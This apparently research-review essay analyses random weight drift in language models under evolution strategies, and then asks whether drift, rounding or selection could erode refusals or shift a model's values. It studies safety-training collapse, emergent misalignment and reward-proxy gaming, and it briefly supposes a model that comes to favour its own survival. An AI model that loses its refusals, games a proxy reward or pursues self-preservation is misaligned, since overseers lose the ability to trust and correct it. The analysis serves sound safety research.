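The best measurements of such a random walk come from models under selection. Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), one after another. They used an evolution strategy for 100 steps per task, with 30 mutated copies per step, and compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When they trained on a single task, the evolution strategy slightly beat GRPO on three of the four. On Countdown, it raised the score from 20.5% to 75.1%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. On chemistry, it needed 300 steps to match GRPO. Even the 100-step runs took about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO.

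An evolution strategy weights each mutation by its normalized score, and the squares of these scores always add up to N, the number of copies. So whatever the copies score, each step moves every weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of about α/√N, where α is the step size. In directions that don't affect the score, this movement is pure noise. If nearly all directions are like that, the squared distance from the starting point after T steps should be

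α²Td / N

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. The formula has no fitted constants, and it holds for the later tasks too:

| After training on | Predicted distance | Evolution strategy | GRPO | MMLU, evolution strategy (%) | MMLU, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
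| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| BoolQ | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8 | 78.3 |

The evolution strategy moved the model roughly 90 times as far as GRPO did. In separate runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the predicted one, both in this model and in a Llama model with three billion weights.

The two methods changed the weights in directions almost exactly at right angles to each other. Yet accuracy didn't collapse at any of the three blends Hoy and colleagues tested on the straight line between the finished models. We would expect this if the evolution strategy made a small useful change to the weights plus a very large one that makes no difference to the trained tasks.

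### Abilities that nobody scores

The large move did affect performance on other tasks. The model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, which was not part of the training. That is about ten times the sampling error for a test with 14,042 questions. It lost roughly a point per hundred steps, as the parabola would predict for a random walk. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about features such as format and length, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, but both changes are too small to mean much with only 541 prompts.

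Hoy and colleagues also measured how far each stage of training shifted the model's output probabilities, using KL divergence. Training on mathematics with the evolution strategy shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. The 0.62 is an average of three runs, one of which reached 1.28, and the median was 0.31. Across all stages, the average shift on the other tasks was 53% as large as the shift on the task in training, compared with 23% for GRPO. These ratios also varied a lot between runs.

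A model can lose an ability when selection for it stops. After the three later tasks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Countdown had fallen from 74.5% to 64.9% on average over three runs, with large differences between runs. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. When GRPO was used to train both models on the same tasks in the same order, their Countdown scores rose slightly, so the later tasks don't seem to conflict with Countdown in themselves. Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model along the evolution strategy's direction harmed its other abilities about as much as moving it in a random direction, which points to drift as the cause.

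Abdi and colleagues saw more severe forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown alone and tracked its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Countdown accuracy had almost peaked by step 200, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

The distance the weights moved can't explain why this model lost more of its earlier abilities. By the random-walk formula, 500 steps at Abdi and colleagues' settings move each weight by about 0.0020, less than the 0.0027 in Hoy and colleagues' four-task run. A smaller model probably has a narrower basin, which would explain part of the difference. HellaSwag was the only test of earlier abilities. Measuring the fall from the best checkpoint also exaggerates it slightly, because which checkpoint scores best depends partly on luck. GRPO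 had a KL penalty in this study but not in Hoy and colleagues', which may have made the contrast between the methods look larger.

Ba and colleagues blame overfitting for the damage, since Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples. In Ba and colleagues' own runs on GSM8K, an evolution strategy moved three models, including the same 1.5-billion-weight model, 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. Average accuracy on five other tasks changed by −0.5, +0.1 and +1.5 points. But these models drifted much less than Abdi and colleagues' did. The sizes of their weight changes roughly fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and Abdi and colleagues' run would have drifted that far in its first 80 steps. So the comparison doesn't show whether overfitting or drift caused the damage. A run of 500 steps on a large training set would be a better test.

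### Ways to reduce the drift

The simplest way to limit drift is to stop when the score stops rising. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence, 300 steps per task caused sharp losses on earlier tasks, while 100 steps mostly avoided them. Using more copies per step also reduces drift. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step levels off at around 30 copies, but the length of the step keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of copies. Using four times as many copies would therefore halve the drift but take four times as much computation.

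Another way to limit drift is to restrict the directions in which the weights can change. *Hyper-ES* first finds up to ten useful directions with short runs of GRPO, then evolves only how they are combined. For a model with half a billion weights, this leaves 960 numbers to search over. This removes most of the room for drift, but finding the directions requires gradients. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) gives some support for restricting directions, though its evidence comes from ordinary gradient fine-tuning of an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Limiting the directions of change consistently preserved earlier abilities. A KL penalty didn't do so reliably, and a strong one could hold back learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities.

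Random directions aren't harmful in themselves. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, compare random-direction steps with gradient steps of the same typical length ℓ. They find that, with few random directions and many weights, a random step raises the loss on earlier tasks by about ½ℓ² times the average curvature of that loss, tr(H)/d, where H is the loss's Hessian and d is the number of weights. For a gradient step, the curvature along the gradient replaces the average. A random step therefore does less damage than a gradient step if the curvature along the gradient is above average, and more if it is below. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) finds the same dependence on average curvature for random updates to a safety-trained model.

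In practice, the steps differ in length. After training on Countdown, Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategy had moved 87 times as far as GRPO, and damage grows with the square of distance. The evolution strategy would have forgotten less than GRPO only if the loss curved more than about 7,600 times as sharply along GRPO's direction as along the average direction.

### Purifying selection

Biologists speak of purifying selection when selection removes harmful mutations and so keeps a trait as it is. An evolution strategy does this for whatever the score measures. In Hoy and colleagues' equations, noise builds up along a direction with curvature λ until selection pulls the weights back as fast as the noise pushes them away. The variance then settles at about

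ασ_R / (2Nσλ)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the copies' scores. If λ is zero, the variance grows forever.

Multiplying by ½λ gives the reduction in score, ασ_R/(4Nσ), which does not depend on λ. A gently curved direction eventually lowers the score as much as a sharply curved one, but takes longer to do so. In 1937 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane similarly found that the burden harmful mutations place on a population depends mostly on how often they arise, because selection removes the worse ones sooner. The delay in gently curved directions also fits the rise and fall that Liang and colleagues saw in long training runs, since these directions reach their full reduction in score late.

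Hoy and colleagues' weights may show direct signs of purifying selection. Almost all of them followed the random walk, but many in the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Hoy and colleagues suggest that the task holds these weights in place, but rounding could also be a cause. One group of 2,560 such weights in Qwen3-4B didn't move at all in 500 steps, which the curvature of the loss can't explain because the weights receive fresh noise at every step. If the run kept its weights in bfloat16, neighbouring values just above 1 would be 0.008 apart, and a typical update of 0.00014 would be lost to rounding.

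In a population where whole copies survive or disappear, purifying selection also has to compete with chance. Kimura's 1962 formula, in its version for asexual organisms, gives the probability that a new mutation eventually takes over a population of N:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the mutation's relative effect on the number of offspring. In a population of N = 1,000, a neutral mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading to every member. A mutation that reduces offspring by 1% has a chance of about 4 in 100 billion, but one that reduces them by 0.01% still has 90% of a neutral mutation's chance. Selection has little effect on mutations whose harm is much smaller than 1/N.

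Applying this to networks would require knowing how many models actually compete to be copied and how much losing an ability reduces the number of copies. A benchmark score measures neither of these. For example, a model that has lost ten points on chemistry is copied just as often as before if nobody who copies it asks about chemistry.

### Muller's ratchet and the error threshold

Even harmful mutations that selection does notice can accumulate in a population without recombination. In 1964 Hermann Muller pointed out that if the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all happen to die or mutate, nothing can recreate them. The next-best group becomes the best, and the process repeats like a ratchet. John Haigh calculated in 1978 that the best group normally contains about

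N e^(−U/s)

individuals, where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per copy and s is now the fraction by which each reduces offspring. In a population of 10,000 with s = 0.02, this is 67 individuals when U is 0.1 but less than one when U is 0.2. The ratchet then turns quickly.

Gaussian noise changes every weight at once, so no copy is free of mutations and U has no clear meaning. Researchers would instead have to measure how much each round of copying changes the rate at which a model is copied, and how often a later change repairs an earlier one. Repairs should be fairly common, because a random change is more likely to help the further a model is from its optimum. With selection, the decline should therefore slow and level off. Merging could also undo some of the damage, and anyone who still has the original file can reset the ratchet completely.

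The chemist Manfred Eigen found a stricter limit in 1971. Suppose a good type leaves A times as many offspring as the rest, and a fraction Q of its offspring inherit what makes it good. It persists only if

QA > 1

If L positions in a genome matter and each has a chance u of a copying error, Q is about e^(−uL), and the condition becomes uL < ln A. A type that leaves twice as many offspring as its competitors can tolerate an average of up to 0.69 harmful errors per copy, while one that leaves 1% more can tolerate only 0.01.

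Q is fairly easy to estimate by adding noise to a working model many times and counting how many of the results still work. But testing only the original weights overestimates Q for later generations, because a copy that has drifted near the edge of the basin tolerates less further noise. A is harder to estimate because it requires data on which models people copy. A also differs between abilities. Few people would copy a model that can't write sentences, so selection could preserve fluent writing despite a lot of noise. An ability that hardly anyone uses might raise the number of copies by only a fraction of a percent, so it would disappear at a much lower error rate.

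### Survival of the flattest

When mutation is frequent, selection can favour a type that replicates more slowly but is more robust to mutation. Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this in 2001 with self-replicating computer programs. At high mutation rates, some slow replicators displaced faster ones because mutations did less harm to the slow replicators' offspring. In Eigen's terms, the more robust type wins if its QA is larger.

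For weights, a flatter model has the lower average loss after mutation if its extra loss beforehand is less than

½σ² [tr(H_sharp) − tr(H_flat)]

Chen and colleagues' noise-trained language model performed slightly worse than the ordinary version when tested without noise, but far better when tested with it. Predicting which of two models would win as copies multiply would therefore require testing both at the noise scale of the actual copying and knowing how strongly the difference in loss affects copying.

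In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), Joel Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution strategies select for this kind of robustness because they improve the average score of many mutated copies of a network instead of the score of the network itself. The networks they evolved for simulated walking tolerated weight changes better than networks trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning.

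Dailey and colleagues' results show that this pressure can be weak in language models. Noise up to a scale of 0.002 hardly changed the original Qwen2.5-7B's average score on Sudoku or Countdown. After the model had been trained for 100 steps with an evolution strategy, the same noise clearly lowered its score, and after 500 steps it lowered the score even more. This must be partly because the trained model's score had further to fall. Even so, newly evolved skills seem easier to lose through drift than the abilities the model started with.

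### Whether drift can raise ability

Drift has no preferred direction, so it raises the average score only if most nearby weight settings are better than the current one. This can happen when a model sits in a small dip in the score, as Liang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-weight model seems to have done on GSM8K. The gain doesn't accumulate, because once the copies have left the dip, further random steps are no more likely to help than in any other model.

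When the original network is not at a local optimum, nearly half of all lineages may be slightly better than it after the first few copies. Without selection, these lineages leave no more copies than the others. As mutations accumulate, the harm from the curvature of the loss outweighs the early gains, and average ability falls. Drift alone can therefore preserve an ability for a while, as long as the weights stay inside the low-loss basin, but it can't keep improving it.

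Drift might still help selection later. Studies of RNA molecules have found that neutral mutations can carry a population to sequences that are one mutation away from new structures. Copies of a language model could spread across the floor of its loss basin in the same way, and some might reach weights where a random change is more likely to be useful. A direct test would be to let copies drift for a few hundred generations without selection, then check whether selection improves them faster than it improves the original.

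## Whether random change shifts a model's values

Random changes to the weights can make a chat model refuse more or fewer requests, depending on the random draw. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made six random changes of equal size to a three-billion-weight Llama model. The changes shifted its rate of compliance with disguised harmful requests by between −7.3 and +6.5 percentage points, and the average shift was close to zero. Selection can turn this variation into a trend if the score rewards compliance or something correlated with it.

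### What researchers can measure

A model's values, meaning what it refuses, prefers or pursues, are hard to test, and most studies test only refusal. Researchers send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Some search the replies for stock refusal phrases. Others use Llama Guard, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, or the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, which counts a reply as an answer only if it carries out the request.

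These counts can contradict one another. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, rounded both the weights and the internal signals of Qwen2-7B to 4 bits, which wrecked the model, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232. The phrase search counted 100% of its replies as harmful because none contained a refusal. Llama Guard flagged 72%, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0%.

A model's refusal rate, even if measured accurately, is weak evidence of its values. A model may refuse a harmful task in conversation but do it as an agent, or comply because it misunderstood the request. Evidence of values would have to include consistent choices across many situations, including some where those choices interfere with the model's other goals. Stated preferences and personality questionnaires come closer to measuring values, but they record how a model describes itself, which may not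 match what it does.

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studies a narrow preference for pandas that models had picked up from training data with no visible connection to pandas. It reports that rounding the weights changes this preference. Only the 8-bit and 4-bit versions gave clean measurements, because at 3 bits even a model without the preference did badly on the test. The study also adds Gaussian noise of the same size as the rounding error. This comparison would also work for broader preferences, but nobody seems to have published such a test of personality or of what a model pursues as an agent.

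### Losing a habit and gaining an aim

A model that stops refusing requests has lost a trained habit. Gaining a coherent new aim would be a much larger change, because many decisions would have to shift in the same direction. For example, a model that came to favour its own survival would have to act on that aim when writing code, giving advice and choosing tools.

Noise mostly changes decisions that were nearly tied. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) measured this in reward models, which are networks trained to score answers the way people would. If m is the gap between the scores of two answers, and s is the typical amount by which rounding changes such gaps, the chance that the reward model's preference reverses is about

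Φ(−|m|/s)

The formula predicts a 16% chance of reversal when the gap equals s and a 2.3% chance when it equals 2s. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9% of reversals involved gaps smaller than 2s. The formula was less accurate for chat models acting as judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would reverse, but 37.6% did.

When a near-tie reverses, the model takes what was already its second choice. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in models that use software tools. The failures of the rounded models correlated at 0.97 with those of the originals, and only 0.18% were new. Google's Gemma-4 already tended to invent plausible tools that didn't exist, and rounding made it do so more often.

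Gradient training can produce something that looks more like a new aim. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have given harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets this as erosion of the model's safety training. If that is right, a model that loses enough of its safety training can seem to have gained a bad character, and random noise could in principle cause the same loss.

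Random noise is very unlikely to reproduce a specific change that training makes. Suppose a misaligned version of a model lies one unit away in weight space, about as far as GRPO moved Qwen3-4B when training it on Countdown. A random walk would typically have to add noise of scale 1 to every weight to move that far in that particular direction, and this is about 50 times the size of a typical weight. If there were a million such versions in different directions, reaching the best-placed one would still take about a fifth as much noise. In either case, the model would stop producing sentences long before the noise grew that large.

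### The argument from dimensions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a more general reason to expect random change to be harmless. Suppose safe behaviour depends on d directions in a weight space with n dimensions. A random update's squared length is spread evenly, on average, across all n dimensions, so a fraction d/n of it falls in the safety directions. With 1,000 safety directions and seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million. As in Shu and colleagues' analysis, the expected harm from a random update of a given length depends on the average curvature, in this case the curvature of the loss on safe responses.

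Some evidence suggests that safety depends on relatively few directions in weight space. The paper cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. In the paper's own measurements, a few directions also account for most of the curvature.

This argument compares updates of the same length, but random mutations are longer in larger models. Gaussian noise of scale σ moves a model of any size by about σ along each safety direction. In the example, noise of scale 0.001 moves the model about 0.03 units within the 1,000 safety directions. A fine-tuning update one unit long would move it equally far if 0.1% of the update's squared length lay in those directions. So a random mutation is safe only if its noise scale is small, however many dimensions the model has.

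### How training escapes the protection

A gradient's direction isn't random, so the share of an update that lies in the safety directions can be much larger than d/n. The paper shows that this can happen even if the first update has no component in those directions.

Suppose the weight a matters for the new task and the weight s matters for safety. Both start at zero, and the training loss is −a − as. The slope along s is −a, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only a. Once a is positive, raising s also lowers the loss, so training starts to increase s. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. If changing s causes harm equal to ½λs², the harm is about λt⁴/8, which grows 16-fold when the training time doubles.

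The paper proves the same fourth-power growth in general, provided that the curvature of the task's loss links the gradient to the safety directions. It describes the damage under these conditions as inevitable, but it doesn't measure the link because doing so would take too much computation. The damage also varies between models. Full fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems raised the average harmfulness of replies from 1.24 to 3.42 on a 1-to-5 scale in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B.

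The paper doesn't cover selection, but the protection should also fail under selection on a task, because that selection follows the gradient on average too. In the two-weight example, copies with a higher s score no better at first, but once a has risen they do, and selection keeps them.

Breeders call this a correlated response: selecting for one trait changes another that tends to vary with it. If ρ is the correlation between task score and refusal rate among the mutated copies, keeping the best of 30 on the task changes the refusal rate by about

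2.0 × ρ × (the standard deviation of refusal rates)

With a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.2, the change is 2 points. It has the same direction in each generation for as long as the correlation lasts, while unselected changes can go in either direction and average out across lineages. Researchers could test this by measuring refusal before and after training a model on arithmetic with an evolution strategy, but nobody seems to have done so.

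### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues were the first to map in detail how random weight changes affect refusal. They moved four chat models with seven or eight billion weights along random directions and sent each altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. They expressed the size of a change, α, as a fraction of the size of each layer's weights. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, an α of 0.25 corresponds to a noise scale of 0.005.

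All four models kept refusing harmful requests near their original weights, but refusal dropped abruptly farther away. Peng and colleagues called the safe region the "safety basin". It was wider in a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model than in the seven-billion-weight version. Scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually, so Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. Chen and colleagues later found that several abilities also stayed nearly constant close to the original weights.

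Only part of the collapse is a change in how Llama 2 responds to harmful requests. Peng and colleagues mainly measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, which counts gibberish as compliance, and at an α of 0.5 the model produced only gibberish. But it was still fluent up to an α of about 0.4, and in part of that range it no longer refused.

Their sample replies show that a random change can damage either refusal or ability first, though two prompts are weak evidence. At an α of −0.25, Llama 2 solved a simple arithmetic problem but began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At +0.25, an equally large change in the opposite direction, it refused to write the tutorial but couldn't solve the arithmetic problem.

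Peng and colleagues summarise the basin with a score called VISAGE, the share of requests a model doesn't comply with, averaged over α from −0.5 to 0.5. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines alignment drift as the fall in this score during training, averaged over 100 random directions. The same measure could detect copies of a model that still refuse every request but have moved close to the edge of the basin.

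As with ability, a model's safety can survive large random changes to its weights but not smaller changes in particular directions. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stays safe when its weights move far along the line between its versions before and after safety training, but becomes unsafe after a short move in harmful directions.

Some random changes make a model safer. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past safety training, and Peng and colleagues tested some that other researchers had tuned to Llama 2 and Vicuna. Small random changes to the models' weights sharply reduced the jailbreaks' success, presumably because these prompts relied on the exact original weights. The Llama 2 result comes from only six prompts.

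### Whether refusal fails before ability

Liu and colleagues measured both the loss of general ability and the increase in harmful replies in the same altered models. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. General ability is average accuracy on 11 benchmarks, and the other columns count harmful replies in three ways. They label the noise scales 1, 1.5 and 2, probably in thousandths, since noise of 1 would be far larger than the weights.

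| Model and change | General ability | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, noise 1 | −2.9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, noise 1.5 | −5.5 | +5.0 | +7.0 | +8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, noise 2 | −7.8 | +6.0 | +14.0 | +15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, 4-bit weights | −2.5 | +10.3 | +10.0 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, 4-bit weights and signals | −11.7 | +15.0 | +28.7 | +28.0 |
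| Qwen2-7B, noise 1 | −3.4 | +1.8 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, noise 1.5 | −6.2 | +0.6 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, noise 2 | −8.8 | −4.8 | +8.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, 4-bit weights | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In the Llama model, refusal and ability decline together under mild noise, and refusal declines faster under strong noise. The highest noise scale raises the share of replies that Llama Guard flags from 8.3% to 22.3% and lowers general ability from 67.8% to 59.9%. In Qwen2-7B, ability declines first. The mildest noise lowers its ability by 3.4 points but changes the rates of harmful replies by at most 2 points, about the sampling error of a test with 300 requests. Qwen2-7B also complied with around 30% of the requests before noise was added, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

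Strong noise lowers Qwen2-7B's count on the HarmBench classifier and raises the other two, probably because a damaged model refuses less often but is also worse at carrying out what it agrees to do.

In Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, refusal declined at slightly weaker noise than arithmetic and general knowledge did. Together, these results don't support a general rule that safety fails before or after ability. The parabola approximation doesn't predict such a rule either, because each behaviour has its own total curvature and each model has its own margin between refusing and complying.

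### Rounding compared with noise of the same size

Rounding Llama-3-8B's weights to 4 bits reduced its ability about as much as the mildest noise did, but added roughly three times as many harmful replies. So the pattern of the errors in the weights may matter as well as their size.

Kaya tested this on three chat models with three or four billion weights. Rounding reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points, from 45.0% to 34.8%. The rounded model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Kaya then changed the weights at random, altering each row by the same amount as the rounding had. Three shuffled versions of the rounding error changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, and three draws of Gaussian noise changed it by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points.

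The real error lowered compliance by 10.3 points, and halving it lowered compliance by 5.8 points. Reversing its sign raised compliance by 3.7 points. The effect is mostly linear, so it changes sign when the error does. Curvature, whose effect doesn't change sign, accounts for about −3.3 points, the average of −10.3 and +3.7. A random mutation of this size is therefore about as likely to make this model more compliant as less.

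The average leaves out real differences between copies. The six random results have a standard deviation of 5 points, while the limited number of prompts alone would produce only about 2. A population of mutated copies would therefore vary in how readily they refuse, and copying would pass those differences on. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal signals largely controls refusal, so a weight change that affects this direction affects replies to many requests at once. This could explain why the differences are so large, but Kaya found only weak support for it, since some changes shifted the signal without changing behaviour.

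Ability tests can miss such shifts. Adding half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B raised its loss by only 0.005 per token but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found larger shifts in the opposite direction among 51 versions of six models. In nine versions, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The largest drop in refusal was in Llama-3.2-1B after fitted rounding by GPTQ.

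GPTQ and a similar fitted method called AWQ produced seven of those nine versions, but only 11 of the 51 overall. If the sample text contains no harmful requests, fitting does nothing to preserve refusal, so some of the error may affect refusal. This is a guess, and Kaya's results don't fit it well. AWQ left Llama-3.2-3B's compliance almost unchanged in those tests and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points, while Kadadekar found that both methods reduced the same model's refusals by more than 20 points. The two studies used different prompts and software. None of these results shows what purely random noise would do, since fitted errors aren't random.

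### Selecting for refusals and preferences

Researchers can use selection to change this kind of behaviour deliberately. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) first used gradients to fine-tune a small set of extra weights, then used the evolution strategy CMA-ES to adjust a few thousand numbers that scale the patterns in those weights. In tests of an assistant's manner, a reward model provided the fitness score.

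They trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's judgements about which replies are more helpful and harmless. The evolved model earned a higher reward than one trained with GRPO using the same kind of extra weights. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, both methods raised the reward. Evolution also changed the extra weights less than GRPO did, by 2.4 times their original size compared with 4.2 times. In the work of Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies moved models much farther than GRPO did, but they searched over billions of weights instead of a few thousand numbers.

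Gradient training determined which patterns the search could adjust, so ESSA doesn't rely on random mutation and selection alone. It does show that, given a suitable starting point, scores on mutated copies are enough to change how a model responds.

The same process could weaken a model's tendency to refuse. If the spread in Kaya's six draws is typical, the most compliant of 30 random copies would comply about 10 points more often than the average copy. Training with gradients is far more effective. In Peng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten harmful examples raised its compliance with AdvBench requests from 0.2% to 85%.

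Liu and colleagues used random changes to make refusals more robust. After ordinary safety training, they scored pairs of opposite mutations on safety data and used the scores to update the weights for ten steps. This reduced the share of harmful replies after 4-bit rounding from 8–14%, depending on how they counted, to 6–8%. It made no difference under the strongest noise in their main comparison, so the evidence that selection can protect refusals from random mutation is weak.

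### When the score is a proxy

A reward model is a measurable proxy for what people want. Korotyshova and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, to compare replies from the evolved Mistral model with those from the GRPO version. GPT-4o rated each model's replies better in 12% of cases and rated the other 76% as ties, so the evolved model's higher reward brought no advantage that GPT-4o could detect. The comparison didn't include the starting model, so it doesn't show how much either method improved the replies. On HelpSteer2, replies grew 19% longer with ESSA and 15% longer with GRPO, which could mean that the answers improved or that the reward model scores longer replies higher.

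Suppose each copy's score is v + e, where v is what people want and e is the proxy's error. If the two vary independently among the copies, both following bell curves, the share of the gain from selection that is real is on average

Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

When the proxy's errors vary as much as real quality does, half of each gain in the proxy score is a gain in real quality. The same formula describes luck on a short test, but luck isn't heritable. If a copy scores well because the reward model overrates a confident tone, its descendants inherit that tone and later generations can build on it. Once real quality stops improving, selection can keep raising the score by increasing the proxy's error alone.

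The point at which selection stops therefore matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on insecure code mastered the task before they became broadly misaligned. In one example, stopping at step 8 instead of step 40 preserved task performance and avoided the misalignment. In some other cases, avoiding misalignment meant stopping after 75 to 87% of the progress on the task. These results come from gradient training, but a selected population that follows the same slope could go through the same stages.

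Small mutations make a proxy harder to use because they produce copies of nearly equal quality, and a rounded reward model makes most of its errors on close comparisons.

If the score included refusals, selection would favor models that keep refusing. Peng and colleagues saw a similar benefit in gradient training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its compliance with harmful requests to 95%, but when they mixed in 100 examples of safe replies, compliance stayed at 0.2%. Selection would protect refusals only for the kinds of request that the score covers. Other refusals could still drift or change as a side effect of selection for the task.

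## Whether copied models in use could evolve this way

Models in everyday use hardly mutate, because nobody adds noise to their weights and computers copy files almost perfectly. People change models on purpose, by fine-tuning them, merging them or rounding their weights, and some of these versions spread much further than others. So selection already happens, but nearly all the variants it acts on come from deliberate changes rather than random mutations.

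### How often copying changes a weight

In a six-month study of silent storage errors in 2007, CERN, the particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 million GB and found 128 MB permanently corrupted, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). A model with eight billion weights at 16 bits each fills 16 GB, so at that rate an unchecked copy would contain about 20 damaged bytes on average. If those bytes held random data, about 80 of the copy's 128 billion bits would be wrong.

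But hardly any copy would be close to this average, because the damage comes in clumps. CERN counted about 500 errors. If they account for all the lost data, each one destroyed about 256 kB, and one error occurred for every 194,000 GB written. About one copy in 12,000 would then have some 128,000 wrong weights, and the rest would have none.

Memory chips also introduce errors. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 0.07 errors per memory device per month in ByteDance's servers, before correction. The faster memory on AI chips is less reliable, with an average of 35 errors per device per month in one older generation.

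Processors can also miscalculate without crashing. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres do this. In tests, the median faulty processor gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours. Spread over all chips, that is roughly one wrong output per chip every 1.2 million hours, although a few very bad chips could raise the true average.

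The table assumes that copying the model takes 16 seconds and involves one memory device and one processor.

| Source of error | Rate | Chance of affecting one 16 GB copy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1 per 194,000 GB written | 1 in 12,000 |
| Server memory, before correction | 0.07 per device per month | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Silent processor error | 1 per 1.2 million hours | 1 in 270 million |

### Why most errors don't reach the next copy

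Error correction removes most memory faults. The memory stores extra check bits, each recording whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap, so when one bit flips, the set of failed checks identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. A common version corrects any single wrong bit in a block and detects any two.

When the hardware detects an error it can't correct, it normally stops the job. Ko and colleagues report that this happened 72 times in 54 days while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. That is about one interruption for every 34 years that a single chip runs. These errors delayed training, but they didn't silently alter the model.

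For files, the usual protection is a checksum, a short number calculated from every bit of the file. The publisher posts the number, and the recipient's software recalculates it and rejects the file if the two don't match. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the chance that a randomly damaged file still matches is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is effectively zero. Storage systems also use checksums internally. In a 2008 study of 1.53 million disk drives, also cited in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, these checksums caught more than 400,000 corrupted blocks over 41 months.

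A checksum can't detect errors introduced before it was calculated. If a faulty chip miscalculates while a developer is fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights, the error goes into the published file and every later copy. This is probably the most likely way for a hardware error to become heritable.

Errors in a running model usually disappear when it restarts, because the program reads the weights from a file into memory and doesn't write them back. The file is like an animal's reproductive cells, and the running model is like the rest of its body, where damage isn't inherited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar point about tiny self-copying machines in the 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. If each machine passes on the original instructions, mistakes in building it don't reach its offspring. The instructions could also be encrypted so that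 a single flipped bit would scramble them completely.

### What a flipped bit does

The mutations that do get through are poor raw material for selection. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B. At an error rate of one in ten billion bits, or about 13 flips among the weights, the model's accuracy on a science test dropped noticeably. At one in a billion, or about 128 flips, its answers were no better than chance in all 100 trials.

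These results fit the earlier estimate that one flip in 16 multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸, which typically wrecks the model. With 13 flips, 56% of copies would contain at least one such weight, and with 128 flips, practically all of them would. The other flips typically change the model very little. Each leaves a normal-sized weight smaller than 2, so it moves the model less than 4 units, while Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.001 moves it 89 units without doing much harm.

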